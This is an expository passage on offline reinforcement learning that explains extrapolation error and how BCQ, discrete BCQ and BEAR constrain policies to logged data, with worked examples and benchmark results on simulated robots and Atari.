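# Support constraints, uncertainty penalties and short model rollouts in reinforcement learning: BCQ, MOPO and MBPO

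## What goes wrong when an agent trusts estimates beyond its data?

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) and model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO) are three reinforcement learning algorithms from 2019 and 2020. Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents use numerical rewards to learn to make sequences of decisions. Such an agent acts on estimates of how much reward an action will bring or what the environment will do next. It learns these estimates from data, and they are poor where data are scarce. An agent that picks the actions its estimates rank highest therefore tends to pick actions whose rewards are overestimated. All three algorithms are designed to limit the harm from these errors.

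### Basic concepts

Researchers usually state the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities T(s' | s, a) for the next state s' after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a simulated walking robot, the state might hold joint angles and velocities, the action might set the joint torques, and the reward might be mostly forward speed.

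A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

The Q-function of a policy, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with an accurate Q-function has no need to look ahead, since it can compare the values of the available actions and take the best. To learn one, an algorithm relies on the Bellman equation: the value of this step equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next step. From a recorded transition (s, a, r, s') it computes the Bellman target

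r + γQ(s', π(s'))

and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards that number. The reward in the target comes from the record. The second term is itself an estimate, and the name for training one value estimate towards another is bootstrapping. In Q-learning, π(s') is simply the action with the highest current estimate at s'.

Finding the action with the highest Q is easy when there are only a few possible actions, but hard when actions are continuous, such as torques. Actor-critic algorithms handle this with two neural networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor outputs an action and is trained to raise the critic's estimate. Because the actor learns from these estimates rather than directly from rewards, it will shift towards an action the critic overestimates as readily as towards one that is actually better.

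In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own data, typically with its latest policy. Many online algorithms are also "off-policy", which means that they store old transitions in a replay buffer and can in principle learn from data that any policy collected. In offline reinforcement learning (older papers say "batch"), the agent cannot interact with the environment and must learn from a fixed dataset. The behaviour policy that collected the data might be a human operator or a mixture of programs. This approach is appealing in fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

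An agent may also learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The agent can then practise on imagined trajectories by repeatedly choosing an action and having the model predict the outcome. An ensemble is several such models trained separately on the same data, and the disagreement among their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Algorithms without a dynamics model, such as BCQ, are called "model-free".

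### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose a state offers three actions, each truly worth 10, and the agent's estimates have independent random errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate averages 10, but the largest of the three averages 10.5. With ten actions, the largest averages about 10.8. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives the average excess for m actions as (m − 1)/(m + 1) and also proves that overestimation can occur without random errors. If the true values are equal and the errors cancel out across the actions but have a mean square of C, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

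Bootstrapping then carries the excess from state to state. If every update added the same half point before discounting, the accumulated overestimate at γ = 0.99 would approach 49.5 points. A uniform excess would do no harm because it would preserve the ranking of the actions, but real errors differ between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better. van Hasselt and colleagues also fitted polynomials to exact values at a handful of states. The more flexible polynomial passed through every sampled point but had larger errors between them, and therefore larger overestimates. This suggests a risk for neural networks, which are also designed to be flexible.

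An online agent can partly correct its overestimates. If its Q-function overrates an action that it has never tried, the policy tries it, the disappointing result enters the buffer, and the estimate comes down. Up to a point the error is even useful, since it leads the agent to explore. But large overestimates can still persist. Van Hasselt and colleagues found them in some Atari games for DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning that collects its own data, and its scores fell as the overestimates set in. An offline agent can't correct its overestimates this way, because it will never try the action and no transition in its dataset contradicts the estimate.

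### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced BCQ in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and named the offline form of the problem extrapolation error, which is the error in a value estimate that comes from state-action pairs missing from the data. It enters through the Bellman target. The dataset supplies s, a, r and s', but the policy being trained supplies the next action π(s'), and the dataset may contain nothing similar to the pair (s', π(s')).

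"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration", which introduced BCQ, traces extrapolation error to three causes. The first is absent data. If the dataset contains nothing similar to the next state s' and the action π(s') that the new policy would choose there, the network's value estimate for that pair can be arbitrarily bad. The second is what the paper calls model bias, a confusing term because no dynamics model is learned. When outcomes are random, the algorithm uses the frequencies in a finite dataset in place of the true transition probabilities, so a risky action that succeeds half the time looks safe if the dataset contains it only once, as a success. The third is training mismatch. The algorithm minimises its average error over the dataset, so the network becomes accurate where the data are dense, which may not be where the new policy goes. Reweighting the data towards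 the new policy's choices helps only if the dataset contains those choices.

An example in the same paper's supplement shows that the error can occur even when all the data come from the optimal policy. There are two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The agent earns 1 for a₁ in s₀ and nothing otherwise. The dataset holds two transitions: a₁ in s₀, leading to s₁, and a₀ in s₁, leading back to s₀. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, values an action by averaging over logged uses of that action in nearby states. Each action was logged only once, so the method gives it the same value in both states: 1/(1 − γ²) for a₁ and γ/(1 − γ²) for a₀. These values are correct for the logged pairs, but a₁ now has the higher value in both states. The resulting policy therefore chooses a₁ in s₁ too, where it earns nothing and the optimal policy never used it.

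### Errors in the value function and errors in the model

That example, like extrapolation error in general, involves an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. Researchers call a state or action out-of-distribution when it is absent from the data or very rare in them. During training, a model-free algorithm computes its targets only at next states that the dataset contains, so only the action can be out-of-distribution. After deployment, an unfamiliar action may lead to unfamiliar states as well.

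A learned dynamics model adds a second source of error because the agent also trains on imagined states, which can lie outside the data. Suppose the model's prediction is off by at most ε per step, and the real environment multiplies any existing error by up to L per step. After k steps, the imagined state can differ from the real one by as much as ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹). With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, that is about 0.26 after ten steps and nearly 12 after thirty. These figures are optimistic because they hold ε fixed, while each wrong prediction takes the next query further from the data, where the model is less accurate.

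Compounding error alone could make imagined returns too high or too low, but optimisation favours overestimates. Training selects policies with high imagined returns, and some of these score well only because the model is wrong along their path. A model trained on data in which the robot never falls might predict that leaning further forward always brings more speed, and the policy would learn to lean. This is model exploitation, in which a policy scores well in the learned model by using the model's errors but does badly in the real environment. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) regard it as a special danger offline, where no further data will correct the model.

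Model errors and value errors can occur together. MBPO and MOPO use value estimates to train their policies on transitions generated by a model, so a wrong model can put the agent in states where the Q-function is also wrong. The argument for using a model anyway is that a policy confined to the data inherits the data's limits. Yu and colleagues point out that logged behaviour is usually suboptimal in both the states it reaches and the actions it takes, and sometimes comes from a different task.

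### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how bad the first channel can be by training a standard actor-critic algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), without letting it interact with its environment. Their main test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward without falling. One DDPG agent collected the data, and a second, newly initialised agent learned from them. They repeated each test with five random seeds and compared the second agent's value estimates with the returns its policy actually achieved.

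In the "final buffer" test, the first agent trained for a million steps with heavy noise added to its actions to make the data varied, and the second agent then learned from all the data collected. In the "concurrent" test, both agents trained at the same time for a million steps on one buffer, which only the first agent filled. In the "imitation" test, a fully trained expert supplied a million transitions.

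The second agent did markedly worse than the data-collecting agent in all three. Its value estimates were unstable on the varied data and diverged on the expert data, where it soon began choosing actions that the expert never took and that its critic rated highly because it had no data on them. Good data therefore did not protect the agent, and expert data may even be harder to learn from, since it rarely includes bad actions and their consequences.

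The shared-buffer result is the most informative of the three. A noisy dataset could explain the first failure and a narrow one the last, but neither explains the gap that opened between the two agents in every trial of the concurrent test. The first agent learned to hop from the same transitions, with the same algorithm, at the same time, so the data were sufficient for an agent of this design. But the buffer recorded only the first agent's actions. When that agent's critic overrated an action, the agent took it and the buffer received the correction. The buffer received no such correction when the second agent's critic overrated a different action.

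The two agents might have diverged because they began with different random weights. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ruled this out in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first reproduced the gap across 57 Atari games. Then, on four games, they froze a trained agent, copied its weights into a passive learner, and trained the copy on data the frozen agent continued to produce. Although the copy started out near-optimal and the data came from the policy it started with, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

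In their other experiments, computing the passive agent's targets from the active agent's networks eliminated the overestimates, but most of the performance gap remained. It also remained when they removed bootstrapping entirely and trained the passive agent by regression on observed returns. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the failure, but that the root cause is a flexible network extrapolating wrongly from data with too few examples of the alternative actions. However, they used Double DQN, which chooses the next action with one network and values it with another. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), this already removes part of the maximisation bias. DDPG has no such safeguard, so overestimation may well cause more of the failure there. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the data in the training batches came from the passive agent's own experience, and vanished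 when half did.

Offline training does not always fail. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG learned to solve two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random behaviour. These problems are so small that random behaviour covers nearly all states and actions. The deciding factor is coverage, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that the new policy would visit.

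### The D4RL datasets and score

Most later comparisons use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a common set of datasets for offline learning. It includes mazes, a robot hand and driving, but the results that bear on BCQ, MBPO and MOPO come mainly from three simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d. Each robot has several datasets, which differ in which policies collected the data.

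| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A randomly initialised policy | 1 million |
| Medium | One partly trained policy | 1 million |
| Medium-replay, or "mixed" | The whole replay buffer from training up to the medium level | 200,920 (Hopper); 101,000 (HalfCheetah); 100,930 (Walker2d) |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts medium and expert data | 2 million |

*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the partly trained policy reaches about a third of expert performance. The medium dataset therefore covers a narrow range of mediocre behavior, while the mixed dataset is smaller but comes from many successive policies.

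The D4RL normalised score is

100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return),

so that 0 corresponds to uniformly random actions and 100 to an expert, for these robots a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent that trained online. Each robot has one pair of reference returns for all its datasets, as *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, which puts hopper-random and hopper-medium on the same scale. On Hopper the expert's return is about 3,234. Behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards and simply imitates the logged actions, earned about 924 from the medium data, a score of 29.0.

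Fu and colleagues also ran unmodified SAC offline, and it too failed on Hopper, so the failure was not specific to DDPG. SAC scored 0.8 on hopper-medium, far below cloning, and −4.3 on halfcheetah-medium, where cloning scored 36.1. On halfcheetah-random, SAC did better than cloning, scoring 30.5 against 2.1. Random behaviour is not worth copying, but it presumably covers a wider range of actions, which gives an unprotected algorithm more to learn from and leaves fewer gaps in its data. Keeping the agent close to its data should therefore help most on the narrow datasets and may reduce performance on the random ones.

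BCQ restricts the policy to actions like those in the data. MBPO, which is designed for agents that keep collecting data, limits how many steps the learned model runs before it restarts from a real state. MOPO lowers the reward the policy receives in simulated experience wherever the model is uncertain.

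## How does BCQ keep the policy within the data?

An offline agent goes wrong when its Bellman targets include values for actions missing from its dataset. BCQ therefore leaves such actions out, both when it computes targets and when it acts. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if the dataset contains every state-action pair that the policy can visit. They prove guarantees for this constraint in problems small enough for a table of values, where a pair is either in the data or not. BCQ approximates the constraint for continuous actions, where almost no pair occurs twice and the test for being "in the data" has to be looser than an exact match.

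### The process that the data describe

Suppose a table holds one value estimate for each state-action pair. A Q-learning algorithm that draws its transitions from a fixed dataset B never meets the real environment, M. It learns about an empirical process, M_B, whose transition probabilities come from counting. If N(s, a, s') is the number of times that action a in state s led to s' in the dataset, then

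p_B(s' | s, a) = N(s, a, s') / Σ N(s, a, s̃),

where the sum runs over all next states s̃. A pair that the dataset lacks has no counts. In M_B it leads to an extra terminal state, s_init, and pays a reward equal to the value that the table held for that pair before training. This convention may look odd, but it matches what Q-learning does: no transition ever updates the entry, so the initial number stays there for good. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning on the dataset converges to the optimal value function of M_B. The algorithm therefore finds the right answer for a process in which some of the rewards are arbitrary.

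For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the dataset has two transitions. The first goes from s₀ to s₁ with reward 0, and the second takes action a in s₁, earns reward 1 and ends the episode. State s₁ also offers an action b, which is not in the dataset. The true value of b is 0, but its Q-table entry starts at 10. Ordinary Q-learning learns Q(s₁, a) = 1, leaves Q(s₁, b) at 10, and gives s₀ the value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The resulting policy takes b and earns nothing. If the maximum at s₁ includes only actions in the dataset, s₀ gets the correct value, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the policy takes a.

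Starting the table at 0 would also have fixed the problem in this example. But a neural network's estimates for unlogged pairs would not stay at 0, because every update at a logged pair also changes them.

### When the error vanishes

The tabular extrapolation error of a policy π is the difference between its true value and its value in M_B:

ε(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Q_B^π(s, a).

A negative ε means that the data make the policy look better than it is. Expanding both values by one step gives a recursion that resembles the Bellman equation:

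ε(s, a) = Σ_s' [p_M(s' | s, a) − p_B(s' | s, a)] · [r(s, a, s') + γ Σ_a' π(a' | s') Q_B^π(s', a')]
 + γ Σ_s' p_M(s' | s, a) Σ_a' π(a' | s') ε(s', a').

The upper line is the error that arises at this step, which is the mismatch between real and empirical transition probabilities, weighted by the value of where those transitions lead. The lower line is the error carried back from later steps. In the example, action b ends the episode with reward 0 in the real environment but with reward 10 in M_B, so ε(s₁, b) = −10. The logged transition out of s₀ matches the real one and adds no error, so ε at s₀ is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, which is the whole gap between the estimated value of 9 and the actual value of 0.

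Lemma 1 of the BCQ paper follows from the recursion. The error is zero for every reward function at every pair the policy visits if and only if p_B equals p_M at all those pairs. The condition covers every reward function because the errors could cancel under a particular one, even where p_B and p_M differ.

In a deterministic environment, one observation of a state-action pair is enough to determine its transition probabilities. This gives Theorem 2, which states that the error is zero for all reward functions if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. The dataset does not have to cover the whole environment, and one logged trajectory is enough for an error-free evaluation of the policy that repeats it.

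Such a policy exists only if the dataset is coherent, meaning that every next state in it is either terminal or the start of some logged transition. Without the second transition in the example, s₁ would have no permitted action, so the constrained maximum would be over an empty set. Data from complete episodes are always coherent, but an episode cut off partway can leave its last state without a logged action.

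Adding the constraint to the usual update gives batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQL, the tabular version of the algorithm:

In its tabular form, BCQ restricts the maximum in the Q-learning update to actions a' for which the pair (s', a') is in the dataset B: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a')].

By Theorem 4, BCQL converges to the best batch-constrained policy in a deterministic environment with a coherent dataset, under standard conditions on the learning rate α and on sampling. That policy can be better than any single trajectory in the dataset. For example, if one trajectory reaches a state quickly and then fails, while another reaches the same state slowly and then succeeds, BCQL combines the fast start of the first with the successful ending of the second.

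Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that BCQL matches or outperforms any behaviour policy from any state in the data. This can fail when the behaviour policy is stochastic, because much of its average return may come from an action that a finite dataset happened to miss, and BCQL cannot use that action. The theorem does guarantee a policy at least as good as every complete trajectory in the dataset.

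The constraint also forbids more than it has to, because it rules out an unlogged action even when that action leads directly to a state in the data. Hepburn, Jin and Montana (2024), in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore constrain only the states, letting the agent move between any two logged states that a single action connects. They prove that in deterministic environments the resulting policy is never worse than BCQL's. But the agent must know which states connect. This is obvious in a grid maze, but for a robot the algorithm has to learn it from the data with a model, which can be wrong.

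### Random outcomes weaken the guarantee

When outcomes are random, BCQL can misjudge the value of a state-action pair even if the pair is in the data. Lemma 1 still applies, but the transition probabilities in the data, p_B, may need infinitely many samples to match the true ones, p_M. Suppose a state offers a safe action worth 0 and ten gambles, each of which pays 10 or −20 with equal probability. The dataset contains the safe action and one trial of each gamble, so the constraint excludes none of them. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one gamble paid 10, in which case BCQL will choose such a gamble and value it at 10, although its expected value is −5. With unlimited data on every pair, BCQL converges to the optimal policy, but only because the constraint then excludes nothing.

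Requiring a minimum probability for each action does not solve this problem either. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, added such a threshold to BCQL and built small environments in which it still failed. The threshold applies to the probability of an action given the state. If a state appears only once in the dataset, the one action logged there has an estimated probability of 1 and passes any threshold, even if little is known about its consequences. In one of these environments, earlier offline algorithms at first did worse as the dataset grew, because larger datasets began to include rare events and the algorithms treated them as reliable evidence. Performance recovered only with very large datasets.

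Liu and colleagues instead set a threshold on the joint probability of state and action, and assign a value of 0, the lowest possible in their setting, to every pair below it. Their algorithm has a performance bound that also holds when outcomes are random. Given enough data and accurate density estimates, the algorithm returns a policy that performs nearly as well as the best policy among those that rarely leave the well-covered pairs.

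### From the table to neural networks

When actions are continuous, as a robot's joint torques are, whether a state-action pair counts as within the data depends on how likely the data-collection process was to choose that action in that state. This probability is hard to estimate when actions have several dimensions, but BCQ only needs samples from the distribution, which are easier to draw.

BCQ samples actions from a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained to imitate the distribution of logged actions in each state. The encoder takes a logged state and action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a short random vector z. The decoder takes the state and a draw of z and outputs a reconstruction of the action. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error and keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal. To propose an action for a state,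 BCQ draws z from the standard normal, clips it to between −0.5 and 0.5, and runs the decoder. Clipping keeps z near the centre of its distribution, which discourages unusual actions.

BCQ also trains two Q-networks and a perturbation network, which makes small corrections to the proposed actions. Each of these networks has a target copy that is updated slowly, so that the Bellman targets change gradually. One training step goes as follows.

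1. Draw 100 transitions (s, a, r, s') from the dataset and train the VAE on their states and actions.
2. For each next state s', draw n = 10 candidate actions from the VAE.
3. Add to each candidate aᵢ the correction ξ(s', aᵢ), each component of which lies between −Φ and Φ.
4. Evaluate every corrected candidate with the target copies of both Q-networks and compute the target y = r + γ maxᵢ [λ min(Q₁, Q₂) + (1 − λ) max(Q₁, Q₂)], where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two estimates at (s', aᵢ) and λ = 0.75.
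5. Train both Q-networks towards y at the logged pair (s, a).
6. Train the perturbation network to raise Q₁ at s, starting from a fresh VAE action.
7. Move the target copies 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

When the agent acts, it draws ten candidate actions for the current state, corrects them, and takes the one with the highest Q₁. DDPG failed on the same data because its actor could choose overestimated actions from anywhere in the action space, and BCQ has no such separate actor.

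### Between imitation and Q-learning

Two settings, n and Φ, determine how far BCQ departs from the data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it takes the action the VAE proposes, which is behavioural cloning. As n grows without limit and Φ widens to the full range of actions, it approaches ordinary Q-learning, with the problems the constraint was meant to prevent.

The two settings, n and Φ, loosen the constraint in different ways. Choosing the best of n candidates can make an action at most n times as likely as it is under the VAE. A kind of action that the VAE proposes 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of appearing among ten candidates and a 63% chance among a hundred. This helps if the rare action is a good one that the behaviour policy seldom took, but hurts if it is a mistake by the VAE that the Q-network overrates. Φ allows any move within a small box around a candidate, regardless of probability,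 even if the data contain nothing there.

Fujimoto and colleagues varied Φ on the expert data from their imitation task. As Φ increased, performance clearly dropped and the value estimates became less stable. Expert data are the hardest test of a large Φ, because the agent has little to gain by moving away from the expert and no data on what happens if it does. With more varied data, a larger Φ might do less harm.

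Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the perturbation network Φ and kept only the choice among N sampled actions. They prove that, in the tabular case, N = 1 gives the value of the behaviour policy, a larger N never gives a worse policy, and the result approaches the best policy within the behaviour policy's support as N grows. Their theory therefore describes the algorithm they ran, unlike BCQ's theorems, which cover a tabular version without Φ.

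Ghasemipour and colleagues found that N = 5 already improved greatly on the cloned policy in almost every D4RL dataset they tried for the walking robots. On halfcheetah-random, picking the best of five random actions raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000. On the medium-expert datasets, however, performance tended to fall at larger N. They suggest this may come from remaining errors in the value estimates.

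EMaQ also replaces the VAE with an autoregressive model, which generates an action one dimension at a time. It did much worse with a VAE, even though policies that simply copied either model scored almost the same. The likely reason is that a VAE learns to decode vectors produced by its encoder, but new proposals are decoded from vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which may not match. If it doesn't, some proposals fall outside the data. Cloning suffers little from a few such actions, but an algorithm that picks the highest-valued of many proposals will favor them if the Q-network overrates them.

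Several recent algorithms sample candidate actions as BCQ does but drop the perturbation network. *Value Flows* (2025) and *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe versions that draw candidates from a cloned behaviour policy and choose the one with the highest estimated value. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) applies a behaviour constraint to short sequences of actions, because people and scripted controllers often act in ways that depend on more than the current state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, treats BCQ's batch constraint as more important than its exact architecture.

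### What BCQ does about unfamiliar states

BCQ directly constrains actions but not states. Only the weighted minimum in the target discourages the policy from heading towards unfamiliar states. This weighted minimum equals the average of the two value estimates minus (λ − ½) times the gap between them. With λ = 0.75, the deduction is a quarter of the gap, so estimates of 8 and 12 give 9 rather than 10. Two networks that start from different random weights should disagree more where they have seen few examples. Actions that lead to rare states therefore tend to lose value, and the policy learns to choose others.

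This protection is indirect and fairly weak. Both Q-networks learn from the same transitions and targets, so their estimates can match and still be wrong. Training also uses only logged states, so the deduction can apply to rare states but not to states missing from the dataset. If the agent reaches a missing state after deployment, the VAE still proposes ten actions, and the agent chooses among them using Q₁ alone.

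Liu and colleagues tested whether a direct check on states would help. They added a second VAE to BCQ to model the distribution of states, and used it to discard the bootstrapped value of any next state that ranked in the least typical 2% of the dataset. On Hopper, with 100,000 noisy expert transitions, plain BCQ at first outperformed both DDPG and cloning but later collapsed, while the version with the filter kept its performance. Because the filter was the only change, the result suggests that the weighted minimum alone let harmful values through, although the comparison covers only one robot and five random seeds.

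### Results on simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with five random seeds and the same settings throughout. They reused the final-buffer, concurrent and imitation datasets on which DDPG had failed. They also added a task with imperfect demonstrations, using 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise (standard deviation 0.3) to its other actions. They compared BCQ with DDPG, a version of DQN that splits each dimension of the action into ten bins, and two forms of behavioural cloning, one with an ordinary network and one with BCQ's VAE.

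BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or outperformed the behaviour policy on all four tasks, and it beat every other algorithm on three of them. Behavioural cloning did best on the imitation task, as expected, because all the data there show expert behaviour and a learned value function can only add mistakes.

The results with imperfect demonstrations are the strongest evidence for BCQ. It clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator after relatively few training steps. Cloning copies the demonstrator's noise along with its skill, and DDPG and DQN rely on their value estimates even for actions that the data don't support. Most of the logged actions are close to the expert's choice, so many of the candidate actions BCQ considers are good, and the random actions give the Q-network examples of what happens when the robot does something else.

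Liu and colleagues saw the later collapse on data generated with the same recipe, though they used a newer version of the Hopper environment and their own training runs. An offline agent has no environment in which to measure its score, so its designer can't simply stop training at the peak. An algorithm that improves and then collapses is therefore much less useful offline than its best score suggests.

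BCQ's value estimates stayed stable on all the tasks, and Fujimoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the constraint dealt with extrapolation error. Another of their experiments shows that stable value estimates don't guarantee that a policy stays close to the data. Using expert data from Hopper, they trained policies to choose the actions on which an ensemble of four or ten Q-networks disagreed least. If disagreement had been a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, these policies would have copied the expert. Their value estimates were stable, but neither ensemble kept them to the expert's actions, and both did worse than BCQ.

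Fujimoto and colleagues found that, with slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates on HalfCheetah's concurrent task sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. They suspected that the VAE had begun to propose actions outside the data, which fits what Ghasemipour and colleagues found when they compared generative models. The policy still performed well in these runs, perhaps because most of the proposed actions were still sensible.

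BCQ does not need good data if the problem is small. Like DDPG, it solved the two toy problems from random behaviour alone, and it did better than DDPG on the two-jointed arm. It could not have done this by imitating the random actions in the data.

BCQ's results were more mixed on harder tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran it on D4RL tasks in which a robot arm operates kitchen appliances and a four-legged robot walks through mazes. They report each method's results at its best setting, which overstates how well all of them perform.

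| D4RL task | Cloning | BCQ | EMaQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 27.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 |
| Kitchen, partial demonstrations | 46.2 | 69.3 | 74.6 |
| Kitchen, mixed demonstrations | 52.5 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| Small maze | 59.0 | 25.5 | 91.0 |
| Small maze, diverse data | 58.8 | 68.0 | 94.0 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the kitchen, BCQ improves most on behavior cloning when the demonstrations are partial or mixed, where it can select and recombine parts of them. It gains nothing when the demonstrations are complete. Its results in the small mazes varied by around 20 points between runs, so its score of 25.5 may reflect instability as much as the constraint. All three methods failed in the large maze, so staying close to the data was evidently not enough there.

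### Discrete actions and the Atari test

With a handful of discrete actions, most of BCQ's machinery becomes unnecessary. A network can output the probability of every action, so there is no need to sample candidates or perturb them. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, replaced the VAE with an ordinary cloning network G and allowed only the actions for which

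G(a | s) / max G(â | s) > τ,

where the maximum is over all actions â. The policy takes the allowed action with the highest Q. If G gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold of τ = 0.3 that they used allows all three, since even the last has 40% of the probability of the first. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first remains. Setting τ to 0 gives Q-learning and moving it towards 1 gives imitation. For the Bellman target they used Double DQN.

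Discrete BCQ was tested on nine Atari games. For each game, a DQN agent was trained online for 10 million steps, then frozen and used to collect 10 million new transitions. In 80% of episodes the agent acted at random a fifth of the time, and in the rest it hardly ever did. Discrete BCQ outperformed every other offline algorithm tested in all nine games. The algorithms without a constraint did poorly. The best of them, QR-DQN, which learns a distribution of returns instead of an average, still generally fell short of the noisy agent that had collected the data. KL-control, which penalises departures from a cloned policy, often did well at first, but then its value estimates diverged downwards.

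On most games, however, BCQ only matched the original DQN agent with its noise switched off. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true offline reinforcement learning. The threshold τ may explain much of this result. In a game with four actions, an agent that acts at random a fifth of the time takes its preferred action with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Each of the others is therefore about 6% as likely as the preferred one, far below the threshold of 30%. With 18 actions the figure is about 1.4%. A cloning network that predicts the agent well will thus leave a single action in most states, and the Q-network can affect the choice only where the cloning network's prediction is uncertain.

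The choice of dataset also matters. Rishabh Agarwal, Dale Schuurmans and Mohammad Norouzi had earlier trained algorithms on the entire 50-million-step history of a DQN agent, and even the unconstrained ones came close to online performance. Such a history mixes many successive policies that prefer different actions in the same state. More actions would therefore pass BCQ's threshold, and its Q-network would have more influence on which one is chosen.

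## Must a policy imitate the data to stay within its support?

The threshold in discrete BCQ can exclude an action that appears thousands of times in the dataset, just because another action is more common. This is stricter than necessary to avoid extrapolation error. A support constraint lets the policy choose any action that the behaviour policy might have chosen, as often as its estimated value justifies. Behaviour regularisation is stricter than a support constraint because it keeps the policy's action frequencies close to those in the data.

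Write β(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) gives the support constraint as a simple implication: if β(a | s) = 0, then π(a | s) = 0. Behaviour regularisation limits or penalises a measure of the difference between the two distributions. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

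KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a | s) ln[π(a | s) / β(a | s)].

### Ten logged actions, one of them best

Suppose the data contain ten actions in some state, each taken 10% of the time. One action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A policy that always takes the best action stays within the support and gets a reward of 1. Its KL divergence from the behaviour policy is ln(1/0.1) = ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), so a limit of 0.5 nats would rule it out. The best policy under that limit takes the best action only about half the time, for an average reward of about 0.5. BCQ, choosing the best of ten sampled candidates without corrections, would take the best action 65% of the time.

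Matching frequencies does not guarantee staying within the support either. A policy might copy the behaviour policy β 99% of the time and take an unlogged action the other 1%. Its KL divergence from the true β would be infinite, but algorithms have to use a fitted model of β. That model usually gives unlogged actions some probability, so the penalty may be small. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu et al., 2022) raises this objection to divergence penalties and instead constrains the policy with an explicit estimate of the density of logged actions.

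### BEAR and the argument for support

The main argument for support constraints comes from Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, who introduced an algorithm called BEAR. They analyse Q-learning in which the Bellman target may use only policies from a restricted set Π. In the limit, the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the optimal value is at most

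γ/(1 − γ)² · [C(Π) · δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · α(Π)].

Here δ is the worst expected Bellman error among policies in Π, averaged over the logged states. C(Π) measures how far those policies can take the agent from the logged states, and α(Π) measures the loss from leaving the optimal policy out of Π. Enlarging Π raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π).

BEAR's set contains every policy that gives zero probability to actions with β(a | s) below a threshold ε. Within that limit, frequencies are free. Kumar and colleagues prove that C(Π) is then at most

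C(β) · [1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ)f)],

where f is the smallest probability with which the data visit any state that these policies can reach. This bound is finite, but it can be very large. With 100 equally visited states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is about 8,900 times C(β). The theorem therefore shows that a support constraint can contain the error, without showing that the error will be small.

The argument also assumes that value estimates are about as accurate for rare logged actions as for common ones. Kumar and colleagues expect this to hold for flexible networks. They tried giving rare actions more weight in training, as their theory recommends, but it made little difference. The assumption is doubtful when outcomes are random, for the same reason that BCQL can overrate a gamble logged only once.

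To apply the constraint without knowing β, BEAR compares samples of actions. It draws actions x from the policy and actions y from a model fitted to the data, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(x, x') − 2 · mean k(x, y) + mean k(y, y').

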